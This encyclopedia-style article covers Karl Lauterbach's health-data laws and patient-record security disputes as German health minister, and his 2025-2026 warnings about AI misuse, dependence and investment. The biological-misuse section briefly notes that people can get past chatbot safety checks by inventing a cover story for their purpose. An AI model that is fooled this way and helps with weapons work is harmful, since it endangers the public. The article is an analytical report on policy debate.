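# Karl Lauterbach on AI progress and risk

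## From epidemiologist to health minister: AI as a tool for medicine, up to May 2025

Karl Lauterbach (born 1963) is a German physician, epidemiologist and politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He was federal minister of health from 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025 and has since chaired the research committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. As minister he promoted artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a tool for medicine, but he also posted publicly about the speed of its progress and its dangers.

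Lauterbach studied medicine in Aachen, San Antonio and Düsseldorf. In 1989 he went to the Harvard School of Public Health, where he earned master's degrees in public health (1990) and in health policy and management (1991), and a doctorate (1995). From 1998 he headed the Institute of Health Economics and Clinical Epidemiology at the University of Cologne. He has been on leave from it since 2005, when he entered the Bundestag. His training in epidemiology, the study of disease across populations, shows in his speeches on AI, which dwell on large data sets, early detection and the quality of care.

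The COVID-19 pandemic made Lauterbach famous. He warned early of a second wave, argued against lifting restrictions too soon, posted constantly on Twitter and had appeared on 30 television talk shows by mid-December 2020. His prominence probably helped him to a strong result in the 2021 election, but it also brought him intense hatred and frequent death threats.

Lauterbach later joined the debate about AI risk, which uses several specialized terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that clearly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Misuse risk is the danger that people deliberately use AI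 to cause harm, as distinct from AI acting against its users' wishes.

### What the Health Data Use Act permits

Lauterbach's work on AI as minister mainly concerned who may use the health data of people with statutory insurance. Germany collects the insurers' billing data at the Health Research Data Centre, a unit of the federal drug regulator BfArM. Until 2024 only bodies on a closed list, such as insurers and universities, could apply to use them. Companies doing commercial research had no access, as the law firm GÖRG noted in *Das Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz* (2024).

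The Health Data Use Act (GDNG), in force since 26 March 2024, abolished the list. Under the text published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), any person or organisation within the scope of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may apply if the data are necessary for one of ten purposes. These include hospital planning, public health statistics, scientific research and the pricing of medicines. Another covers the development and safety monitoring of drugs, medical devices and AI systems in health care, and expressly includes training, validating and testing such systems. The Act bans using the data for decisions about insurance contracts, decisions that disadvantage an individual, harmful products such as tobacco, and advertising or market research.

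A coordination office, also at BfArM, helps applicants find data and forwards their requests. It must approve any project that links the centre's data with the cancer registries of the German states. Under the *Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), anyone who tries to re-identify patients faces up to a year in prison, or up to three years if they act for money or to harm somebody. The same law lets hospitals and practices reuse their own patients' data for research and quality assurance without asking for consent, as long as they pseudonymise the data by replacing identifying details with a code. Insurers may now search the data they hold for signs of cancer, rare diseases or dangerous drug combinations and alert the person concerned, who can object to the search.

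### The patient record: from opt-in to opt-out

Billing data show what a doctor charged for but contain few of the findings, laboratory values and images that a medical AI system could learn from. These were to come from the electronic patient record (ePA). People with statutory insurance had been able to request one since 2021, but only about one percent did, according to the political monthly Blätter. Under the Digital Act of March 2024, insurers now create a record for everyone who does not object, and doctors must fill it.

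The Health Data Use Act made the same switch for research. Data from a patient's record used to reach the research centre only with the patient's informed consent, but now goes there automatically unless the patient objects. People who do nothing therefore get a record and, in time, have much of it copied into the research pool. Lauterbach openly defended the opt-out, arguing that research would never get the volume of data it needs without it.

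Suppose a doctor prescribes a blood-pressure drug to a woman with statutory insurance, and the prescription appears in the medication list of her record. Under the ministry's January 2025 regulation, the *Verordnung zur näheren Regelung von Verfahren nach dem Gesetz zur verbesserten Nutzung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), her insurer pseudonymises and encrypts the entry and sends it to the research centre with a working number. The insurer does not send the entry if she has objected to the transfer or restricted access to the entry, or if no reliable automatic method exists for pseudonymising it.

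The insurer sends the same working number, with a temporary pseudonym but without the prescription, to a trust centre at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute. The trust centre converts the temporary pseudonym into a permanent one, which stays the same if she changes insurer, passes it to the research centre and deletes its own copy. The research centre uses the working number to match the pseudonym to the prescription, which it adds to the billing data it already holds on her. It never receives her name, but it holds her year of birth, sex, postcode and dated diagnoses. This combination can single out a person, so the regulation obliges the centre to assess the risk of re-identification before it releases results.

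A company that wants to train a model to predict side effects would then apply to the centre, stating its purpose, its method, the people involved and why it needs these data. The centre has three months to decide, which it can extend once by a month, and lists the project in a public register. The company's staff may see individual records only in pseudonymised or anonymised form, inside a secure computing environment that the centre controls. Access to pseudonymised records should normally last no more than 30 working days per application, which is little time for training a large model. Only anonymised results may leave the secure environment. The provision on results has no separate rule for trained models, although these can retain traces of the records they were trained on.

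The data flow described above is planned. The regulation gave a working group until 31 March 2025 to settle a pseudonymisation method for the medication list only, and each further type of document needs a separate decision.

### What he promised from AI

Lauterbach set out his hopes to doctors at the opening of a German Medical Association event series on AI, in a speech covered by DocCheck, a news site for the medical profession. He told them that better medicine was within reach with the right mindset, and that Germany's late start in digitalisation could become an advantage. He called American data completely fragmented, but said Germany would be able to link patient records, insurers' data and medical registries in one research centre. He was interested in both deep learning and generative AI. His example of deep learning was AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino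 acid sequence. He expected that generative AI could help produce referrals, medication plans and diagnostic assessments.

AlphaFold offers only limited support for Lauterbach's data policy. It learned from protein sequences and structures, not patient records, so its success does not show how much linked German records would yield. At the same event, Eva Winkler, a medical ethicist at Heidelberg, raised a more direct problem. She presented an evaluation in which a wrong suggestion from an AI system halved the likelihood that inexperienced doctors would reach the correct assessment. Among experienced doctors, the share of correct treatment fell from almost 90 percent to almost 70 percent.

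In November 2024 he went further in a speech at a digital health conference held by the industry association Bitkom. As the technology news site heise online reported in *Lauterbach on health data*, he called German health care very expensive and "mediocre at best", and promised that the record would dramatically improve treatment. He said AI would recognise very early stages of cancer from protein patterns in the blood. He also said doctors should rely on AI more for second opinions, which would relieve the system as 15 million baby boomers retire and become patients. Winkler's figures are especially relevant to this last proposal, because a second opinion helps only if the doctor can tell when it is wrong.

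The speech centred on data. Lauterbach said that practices in Germany record a billion contacts between doctors and patients each year, and that the aim was to build the largest and most representative health data set in the world, "AI-ready" from the outset and suitable for training generative models. The data set would not be fully representative, however, because the record covers neither the privately insured nor people who object. He also assured the audience that the data set would never leave the secure environment. Under the regulation issued two months later, pseudonymised individual records must stay there, but the centre may hand out anonymised standardised data sets. The regulation also required a plan for a separate route by which record data could go to third parties.

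Lauterbach then made the remark that drew most attention, in heise online's translation: "We are in talks with Meta, with OpenAI, with Google". He said that all of them were interested in using their language models on the data set or in working on it, and that the government was also trying to bring German solutions forward. According to *Lauterbach sieht enorme Chancen digitaler Gesundheitsdaten*, another report of a speech he gave to a Bitkom congress, he predicted very great worldwide interest in the data.

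Lauterbach claimed that talks were under way and that the companies were interested. He announced no contract or access, and he did not say how far the talks had gone. *Massive Kritik an elektronischer Patientenakte (ePA) von Datenschützer, Forschungsexperte und Ärzteschaft*, a report on a congress of critical doctors at the end of November, soon gave a harsher version, presenting the talks as a way to let the corporations use Germans' medical data for commercial ends. This went further than his quoted words, but the worry had some basis in law. Any of the three companies could apply under the new Act, and a profit motive is no ground for refusal. However, the Act's wording would let them train only systems for health care, and a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to classify as one.

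### Objections on privacy

Privacy campaigners had attacked the Act before that speech. In 2024 they gave Lauterbach a BigBrotherAward, a negative prize for threats to privacy. In their citation, *Federal Minister for Health, Karl Lauterbach*, they accused him of delivering health data "as prey to commercial and political interests". Lauterbach answered that data protection and data use were in balance, and that a project's purpose mattered, not the applicant's identity. His ministry, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, also explained in its draft *Verordnung zur näheren Regelung von Verfahren nach dem Gesetz zur verbesserten Nutzung* that the changes, including the wider purposes, brought German procedure closer to the coming European Health Data Space, the EU's common framework for sharing health data.

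The ministry kept the opt-out but spelled out how to use it. Patients can refuse all transfers of their record data, or only transfers for particular purposes, such as developing AI systems and medicines. They can do this in an app or through an ombudsman's office at their insurer. If they refuse all transfers, the research centre must delete the data it has already received, except data in use in a research project. The app must also show patients which data have gone to the centre and when.

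These rights cover the record, but the dispute over the billing data is older, and the civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has supported a legal challenge in it. Its court filing of February 2026, *Weiterbetreiben des Verfahrens* (2026), argues that storing all the data in one place creates considerable risks which no practical advantage justifies, and demands a right to object without giving reasons. The ministry's regulation keeps the trust centre separate from the research centre in premises, staff and technology, and requires a data protection assessment before the first release of data, but it leaves in place the central store that the challengers object to.

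### The security dispute

The sharpest criticism concerned the record itself. On 27 December 2024, the security researchers Martin Tschirsich and Bianca Kastl showed at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, that outsiders could get into the new record. heise online's *38C3* describes weaknesses in how organisations issued health cards and practice credentials, and in how the system checked them. A single compromised practice gave access to about 1,000 to 1,500 records. The researchers said the combined flaws made all 70 million records accessible. According to the club's announcement of the talk, as reposted on Calendify, Lauterbach had given an assurance that nobody had yet managed to hack such a system.

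Gematik, the mostly state-owned company that runs Germany's digital health network, first called one of the attacks "not very likely" in practice. Kastl replied that the two had just carried it out. The ministry answered more fully on 11 February 2025, in a reply to questions from the Left published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte „ePA für alle“* (2025). Researchers had told gematik of a weakness in late August 2024, and gematik had judged the scenario theoretical. In mid-December the researchers showed a previously unknown way of obtaining and misusing practice credentials. The ministry still denied any gap in gematik's specifications, arguing that an attacker first had to enter the network illegally. This defence is weak, because attackers are willing to break the law and the researchers' complaint was that the design relied on credentials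 outsiders could obtain.

The practical response was more substantial:

- During the pilot, which began on 15 January 2025 in Hamburg, Franconia and part of North Rhine-Westphalia, only practices and other providers on an approved list could open records.
- Before the national launch, the ministry promised stricter procedures for issuing and blocking cards, and an additional proof of treatment based on features of the patient's own card.
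- It also promised a limit on new access rights and monitoring for unusual activity.

Lauterbach promised more than this. He pledged a start "ohne Restrisiko" (without residual risk), with every security problem solved before the national launch, according to *Schlagwort*, a running list of articles on the record at the digital rights site netzpolitik.org. Twenty-eight associations of patients, doctors, consumers and digital campaigners asked in an open letter for independent experts to examine the system. A spokesman for the club, quoted by heise online in *E-patient file*, said the claim that the system was secure was untrue. The ministry referred to its work with the Federal Office for Information Security and to outside reports that gematik had already commissioned. The Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt (2025), a state data protection commissioner, credited the system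 with a high standard of security in principle but saw an urgent need to close the gap.

The record became available nationwide on 29 April 2025. heise online's *E-patient file* (2025) reports that gematik announced the next day that it had closed another security hole with an "immediate measure", after new findings from the club. The hole came to light despite a pledge of no residual risk. Lauterbach left the ministry a week later.

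Care providers had to use the record from 1 October 2025, as Left members noted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Die elektronische Patientenakte* (2025). At the club's congress that December, Kastl said the problems with proving identity persisted, according to heise online's *39C3*. The ministry has continued Lauterbach's course under his successor, Nina Warken. Its next digital health bill, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium's *Referentenentwurf GeDIG* (2026), describes the nationwide record as one of the great advances of recent years.

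## What he has said about AI's speed and dangers, 2023 to 2026

Few of Lauterbach's posts on AI can be traced. Those that can are about medicine and Germany's position in AI, and he doesn't name a researcher or respond to a particular breakthrough in any of them. He gave his starkest traceable warning about misuse in a newspaper interview in September 2026.

### Posts on X

The main source for the posts is PPQ's *KI-Guru Lauterbach* (2026), an article on a satirical blog hostile to him. In January 2025, while still minister, he wrote that digitalisation was improving medicine ever more clearly as AI supported doctors. He added that Germany was catching up after 20 years of very expensive standstill. In another post, which the blog does not date, he promised that AI would improve treatment and research and cut much bureaucracy.

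In January 2025 these were still largely hopes, because the electronic patient record was only starting its pilot. PPQ also points out that the SPD had been in government for 16 of the 20 years he complained about. The blog claims he had posted about AI only once before 2025, but does not explain how it counted.

After leaving the ministry, Lauterbach met Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister since May 2025, and wrote that the two agreed Germany urgently needed a large AI platform of its own. Otherwise, he wrote, "verlieren wir unsere Sicherheit und ökonomische Zukunft" (we will lose our security and economic future). He gives no reasons for this strong prediction in the quoted lines.

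### The September 2026 interview

In mid-September 2026, Lauterbach said that AI can very soon develop substances that terrorists could use, according to the headline of *Lauterbach*, Jochen Gaugele's interview with him for the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger. The Kölnische Rundschau ran the interview under the same headline. As minister, Lauterbach had praised AI for what it could do in biology and medicine, but he was now warning that terrorists could profit from similar abilities.

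The interview came out during an intense public debate about AI. On 11 September, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-Firma* (2026) reported that an AI company had blocked activity connected with possible bioweapons research. Three days later, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) described a growing number of AI developers who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and other experts who found this exaggerated. Kretschmer's *Auch Chinas KP-Führung fürchtet Kontrollverlust durch KI* (2026) reported that the heads of American technology companies were giving similar warnings, while Chinese party officials worried mainly about keeping power. An employee's departure from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, added to the alarm. Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026) reported that some insiders saw a real risk of extinction within a few years.

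### Evidence on biological misuse

Others in the Bundestag shared this concern. In July 2026 its technology assessment office presented a report on biotechnology, AI and the spread of bioweapons for public discussion. The defence committee had prompted the study, according to the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026). Lauterbach's research committee covers technology assessment, so the subject had come up in his own field of work two months before the interview.

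The Walsroder Zeitung article *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen* reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and expert on biological threats, was so shocked by a chatbot's suggestions that he had to go out for fresh air. His reaction matters because he can judge whether such suggestions are dangerous, but his conversation with the chatbot does not show how far someone without his training would get.

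The blocked activity reported by Deutsches Ärzteblatt is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the company took the danger seriously and that its checks caught something, but this was only "possible" weapons research, and legitimate work in biology can look similar. A count of blocked cases leaves out any that a company missed.

Criminals can get around these checks by making up a story for the chatbot, which matters for Lauterbach's warning. The title of *Biowaffen durch KI-Einsatz* (2026), an article in which a security researcher at Osnabrück University assesses the danger, makes this point. A safeguard that relies on what users say about their purpose will therefore stop only some of them. The article describes AI and new genetic engineering as making dangerous germs easier to develop, but it also considers the difficulties of carrying out such plans. A person who has obtained advice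 still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *So befeuert KI den Einsatz neuartiger Biowaffen* notes that international law bans the use of genetically modified organisms as weapons of war, but terrorists are unlikely to respect a ban.

The evidence supports Lauterbach's concern better than it supports his wording. AI can make part of the work easier, and companies already have reason to watch for misuse. But saying that AI can "develop" such substances suggests that it does all the work, when people would still have to carry out the practical steps. His "very soon" is also too vague to test.

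### Loss of control and extinction

Lauterbach's warning about terrorists concerns misuse and does not presuppose superintelligence, so it could be right even if the extinction scenarios are wrong. Some critics regard those scenarios as science fiction, and the Schwarzwälder Bote's *Diese konkreten Gefahren drohen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* raises the question of whether they distract from real dangers. The headline claim does not commit Lauterbach to either side of that dispute.

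The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, found that current systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control but were making progress in relevant abilities (cited in Fersen 2026, *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*). AI is advancing so quickly that this finding may soon be out of date.

Fersen also argues that a country cannot protect itself from a rival's superintelligence by building its own unless it can control what it builds. Lauterbach's post called for a German AI platform, a much more modest aim, but his case has a similar limit. Although such a platform could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, German ownership alone would not make a powerful model controllable or prevent its misuse.

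### The warning about dependence in November 2026

Lauterbach raised the issue of dependence again in remarks to *Der Spiegel* after visiting AI companies and laboratories in the United States and China. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor*, an agency report of 21 November 2026, he was dismayed that Germany was, for the first time, not playing a major part in shaping a new technology. He said the two leading AI nations saw Germany as an onlooker and a customer.

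He warned German companies against continuing to rely on the leading American AI providers. He argued that industrial companies help train and improve the providers' models by using them, so their know-how drains away and Germany becomes more dependent and easier to blackmail. He compared this to a needle drawing off the country's economic lifeblood.

The warning about blackmail is stronger than the one about losing know-how. Whether a company loses know-how depends on what it shares and whether its contract lets the provider train on it. But even without such training, the provider or its government could blackmail a company that has built its work around a foreign model by threatening to cut off access.

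## What he asks governments to do, 2025 and 2026

Since leaving the health ministry, Lauterbach has warned that AI needs control and has pressed the German government to spend much more on developing it. His demands for spending are more specific than his calls for control. As chair of the research committee, he has public attention and some influence over what parliament discusses, but little power to decide anything.

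### What the committee chair can do

A Bundestag committee prepares decisions for the full parliament. The chair calls its meetings, sets the agenda and leads the discussion, but a majority of members can change the agenda. The committee can question ministers, hold public hearings with experts and choose subjects to discuss within its field. When parliament refers a bill or motion to the committee, it recommends whether to adopt, amend or reject it. The full Bundestag then votes, and Lauterbach has one vote like every other member.

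In May 2024, for example, the committee's predecessor, chaired by Kai Gehring of the Greens, held a hearing with experts on a Christian Democratic (CDU/CSU) motion to strengthen AI as a key technology for Germany. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), it was the lead committee on the motion, and others, including those for home affairs and the economy, only advised. The lead committee writes the recommendation, so it matters a great deal which committee leads.

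The bill that sets out how Germany applies the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, went to the Bundestag's committee for digital affairs, not to Lauterbach's committee. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* contains the digital committee's recommendation. A committee chair also does not control the agenda of the full parliament. The Bundestag debated AI regulation on 25 September 2026 because the Greens had asked for the debate, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

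The committee cannot release money either. The finance ministry drafts the federal budget, the budget committee examines it and the Bundestag passes it.

### International rules and the question of a pause

In mid-September 2026, around the time of Lauterbach's interview with Gaugele about terrorist misuse, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported that calls for international AI rules were growing in German politics. It ran a picture of Lauterbach with a caption about his warning of the risks of uncontrolled AI.

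This places him among politicians who want more control over AI. His traceable statements do not make clear whether he favours a treaty, a new agency or common safety tests, or how capable a model would have to be before the rules applied to it.

It is also unclear whether he would slow AI development. The question was topical because the head of Anthropic had just called for better control across the industry and slower development of powerful models, and other heads of AI companies had agreed. Responding as researchers in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) favoured regulation and evaluation, and regarded the risks as real but hard to measure.

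In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), the campaign group PauseAI Germany explicitly calls for a halt, demanding a ban under international law on developing superintelligence. States would lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve training runs.

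No statement traceable to Lauterbach goes nearly this far. In November 2026 he urged Germany and Europe to "aggressively" pursue ambitious models of their own, which would be odd if he supported a general halt. He could still favour a slowdown among the leading companies, but he would have to explain why Europe should be exempt.

### What EU law already requires

EU law already requires much of what a politician worried about misuse might demand. According to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, chapter five of the AI Act took effect in summer 2025 and covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are somewhat looser for open-source models.

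Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including with tests that deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU
- report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office
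- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The systemic risks listed in the introduction to the Act include a model making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and people having trouble keeping a model under control. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

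The EU therefore already has binding rules on the danger Lauterbach described in September, but providers do most of the testing themselves and need no licence to release a model. The Act also cannot stop a terrorist outside Europe from using a model that its maker never offered in the EU. International rules could close this gap, which is the best reason to want them on top of European law.

In 2026 the EU delayed another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties depend on a system's use. Makers of software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, for example, have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but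 must still obey the law on medical devices.

The delay matters little for Lauterbach's warning about terrorists, because it does not change the duties for general-purpose models. It matters more for his hope as minister that doctors would rely on AI more often, because the rules meant to make such tools reliable will come later than planned.

### The government's line on regulation

The Act required member states to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline because its previous coalition government, which included Lauterbach, had collapsed. A draft law of September 2025 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, as Science Media Center Germany explains.

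The present government has mostly worried about having too many rules. In a speech to the Bundestag in March 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, the digital minister Wildberger (2026) described a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20 percent more efficient. Her first customer was an American company, which he blamed on slower rules and harder implementation in Germany. A month later, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised exhibitors at the Hanover trade fair that he would get industrial AI taken out of the EU rules. Edinger (2026), in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, an article in the left-wing daily Junge Welt, saw this as a favour to business.

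The government sounds stricter on the most powerful models. At the United Nations in September, Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments and called for better testing before release and mandatory reporting of security flaws, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). His proposals are more concrete than anything traceable to Lauterbach, and they resemble what the EU already requires of models with systemic risk. An obvious obstacle is that US President Donald Trump, whose government has jurisdiction over the leading American companies, had rejected stricter regulation shortly before.

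Merz and Wadephul do not necessarily contradict each other. A government can want fewer rules for a machine that predicts when a bearing will fail and more for a model that could help design a pathogen. This becomes difficult when a manufacturer builds its product on a general-purpose model, because both sets of rules then apply to the same machine.

### More money for German and European models

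Lauterbach made his main demand on investment in the same *Spiegel* interview as his warning about dependence. The news agency dts summarised the interview on 21 November 2026 in a report published by Unternehmen-Heute. He said Germany had fallen far behind and played no leading or decisive part anywhere in AI. He argued that Germany and Europe should develop ambitious models of their own, which he thought was still possible, but only with far more investment than the government was planning. If people agreed on that aim, he said, "dann sind tatsächlich andere Summen notwendig" (then different sums really are needed).

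The agency report gives no figure for these sums and no breakdown of how much should come from the state, companies and other European countries. Without a figure, nobody can check his demand against the federal budget or work out what Germany would have to give up to meet it.

The only project he discussed was Wildberger's initiative to build more data centres. He called the strategy right but not ambitious enough, and said it would at best make Germany "a small player" at the margins.

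There is good evidence that Europe lacks computing power. In an interview with FAZ (2026), the economist Monika Schnitzer said that "we" have five percent of the world's computing capacity but 20 percent of its economic output, figures that fit Europe rather than Germany alone. But investment has begun. In its *Abschlussbericht*, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a government commission on competition and AI, put the 2025 total for large German data centre projects at about €12 billion.

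More data centres would not necessarily give Lauterbach the models he wants, because a German data centre can also run American models for German customers. Germany would rely less on foreign hardware owners, but the dependence on American model providers that he complained about in the same interview would remain.

### The government's answer, and his own party's part in it

Lauterbach was criticising a government that includes his own party. The SPD has governed with the CDU/CSU since May 2025, when SPD leader Lars Klingbeil became finance minister. Lauterbach's demand for more money was therefore directed at Klingbeil as well as at the Christian Democrat who runs the digital ministry.

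The government does not dispute that Germany is behind. In July 2026 the Chancellery set up a task force that was to start by taking stock of existing AI measures, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026). In late August, business representatives warned the cabinet at a retreat in Neuhardenberg that Germany and Europe could fall behind, as Deutschlandfunk's *Wirtschaft warnt vor Rückständigkeit bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported. The government aimed to become number three in AI. *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) concluded that the government had apparently given up on a real top position.

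At the Digital Summit in early November, Wildberger presented a plan to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. The government felt it was under heavy time pressure by then, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026). Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) criticized the plan as the ministries talking to themselves, and pointed out that the target date falls a year after the current parliamentary term ends, so the next government would have to answer for the result.

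Two days before the dts report appeared, Wildberger said that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026). The dts report contains no reply from him to Lauterbach. The nearest thing to an answer came on 30 November, when he said he thought Europe could catch up (*Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*, 2026), though he may not have meant it as a reply.

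Lauterbach also thinks Europe can catch up, so the two men differ mainly on the scale of the effort. "Number three" could mean a serious competitor or a distant third. A distant third would be close to the small player at the edge that Lauterbach does not want Germany to be.

### From research to patient care

Lauterbach had made a related complaint about medical research a few weeks earlier, at a Berlin conference held by the business newspaper Handelsblatt. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on 9 November 2026 that he rated Germany's basic research as among the best but said Germany and Europe were too slow to turn it into treatment, a step specialists call translation.

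He said Germany had plenty of good ideas but lacked venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies at high risk. The United States and other countries were ahead, he said, and sums on the American scale were "hardly possible" in Germany. He called the European Medicines Agency (EMA) good but often much slower than the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and said that in many fields the EU was less willing to accept innovative designs for clinical studies.

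These remarks concerned medical research in general, and not all of them apply to AI. A faster EMA could speed up access to drugs discovered with the help of AI, but it would do little for diagnostic software, because the EMA does not license medical devices. Separate certification bodies assess most such software in the EU.

The point about capital carries over more directly, and it makes his later demand harder to meet. If private investors in Germany can hardly raise as much as American investors do for medical start-ups, they will probably struggle even more to fund frontier models, which need huge amounts of computing power. Much of the money would then have to come from the state or a joint European effort.

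He can at least do something about translation in his present post. He said his committee was working on comprehensive recommendations. They will not be binding, but they could list the laws and budget lines that need changing.

### Do the demands fit together?

Controlling AI and investing in it are compatible if a country needs strong AI of its own to have a say in the rules. The government's competition commission, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, comes close to this view in its final report, which defines sovereignty as the ability to build one's own infrastructure, help shape the rules and compete as an equal. Schnitzer added a security argument in her FAZ interview, saying that nobody wants sensitive applications in the hands of owners who may one day stop being friendly.

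*Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, a July 2026 motion by Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, referred to a step the US administration took in June concerning the use of Anthropic's newest models. That step also bears on the danger of depending on American suppliers.

The AI Act is evidence against the claim that only AI powers can write rules. The EU passed it in 2024, although American companies led the field, because it could bar companies that didn't comply from a large market. But that threat becomes less believable the more European industry depends on American models, and to that extent the case for investment holds.

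The opposing argument is that another well-funded competitor makes the race faster and harder to control. According to *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist and former chair of the German Ethics Council, was concerned about the global AI race and recalled that researchers had warned of uncontrollable risks for years. Any agreement to slow down would have to include the new European developer, which would have a large public investment to protect. European politicians might also be less strict with a company they had funded.

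How much this matters depends on what the money buys. A European developer far behind the leaders would probably not speed them up, and computing power for hospitals or safety testing would add little to the race. An "aggressive" attempt to build frontier models would add more, especially if it succeeded. Lauterbach could reduce the conflict by making public money conditional on outside safety tests.

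Of these arguments, Lauterbach himself has clearly made only the one about dependence, in his remarks to *Der Spiegel*. His regret that Germany is not helping to shape the technology is close to the argument about influence, but that argument is about shaping the rules for the technology. The argument that investment feeds the race does not appear in his traceable statements.

His concern about know-how is also in some tension with his record as minister. In 2024 he presented the interest of Google, Meta and OpenAI in German health data as good news, heise online reported. The secure environment planned under the Health Data Use Act may explain the difference, since a company that puts its own data into a commercial AI service has no such protection by default. He may also have become more wary of American providers since then.

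## How German politicians and researchers have argued over these warnings, autumn 2026

Direct replies to Lauterbach are hard to find. German politicians and researchers argued a great deal in autumn 2026 about whether AI was becoming dangerous, but they were mostly responding to the heads of American AI companies, who had warned of the risks and asked for slower development. Much of the argument was about who was giving the warnings and why.

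### Replies to Lauterbach himself

The clearest reply aimed at Lauterbach personally came from PPQ, the satirical blog that collected his posts. Its writers reminded him of the SPD's years in government and mocked him as an AI guru who had come late to the subject. Neither point bears on whether Germany needs its own AI platform, and coming late to AI doesn't make him wrong about it.

Lauterbach's September warning to Gaugele about terrorists seems to have drawn less response, probably because more dramatic warnings came out the same week, several of them about human extinction. In late November, Wildberger said that Europe could catch up, which touched on Lauterbach's complaint about investment but not on the dangers.

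The rest of the debate concerned the same dangers, but as far as can be traced it was not addressed to him.

### The Bundestag debate of 25 September

The Greens had asked for an "Aktuelle Stunde", a topical debate with short speeches and no vote. Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked them for it, the Rhein-Zeitung reported. Members of several groups called for more safety and more independence in AI, citing the rapid development of new applications. They also discussed whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and whether the state can keep its promise to protect people. It is unclear whether Lauterbach spoke.

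The parties could easily agree on safety and independence because doing so did not require them to write rules or find money. Their motions and written questions from the same year show more clearly where they differ.

In a July motion, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen noted that the US administration had put Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June, cutting off foreign users, and called this a wake-up call for Europe. In October, the party asked the government to strengthen state oversight and push for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026).

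The export controls are also the best evidence for Lauterbach's later warning that dependence makes Germany easier to blackmail, because they show that a foreign government can cut off access to a model at short notice. However, they do not show that Washington would use this power to blackmail an ally into making concessions.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party and the largest opposition group, has put more weight on catching up. In June the Bundestag debated the party's motion for a national push to the top of the digital world (Hausding, 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*). In October the AfD also raised safety, asking the government what Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute was supposed to do (Bundestag, 2026, *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute*).

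Another set of AfD questions concerned the risks and limits of large language models. They were prompted by the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to quickly find weaknesses in existing software, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). The government must answer written questions, but asking them does not commit a party to anything, so they do not show whether the AfD would vote for stricter rules.

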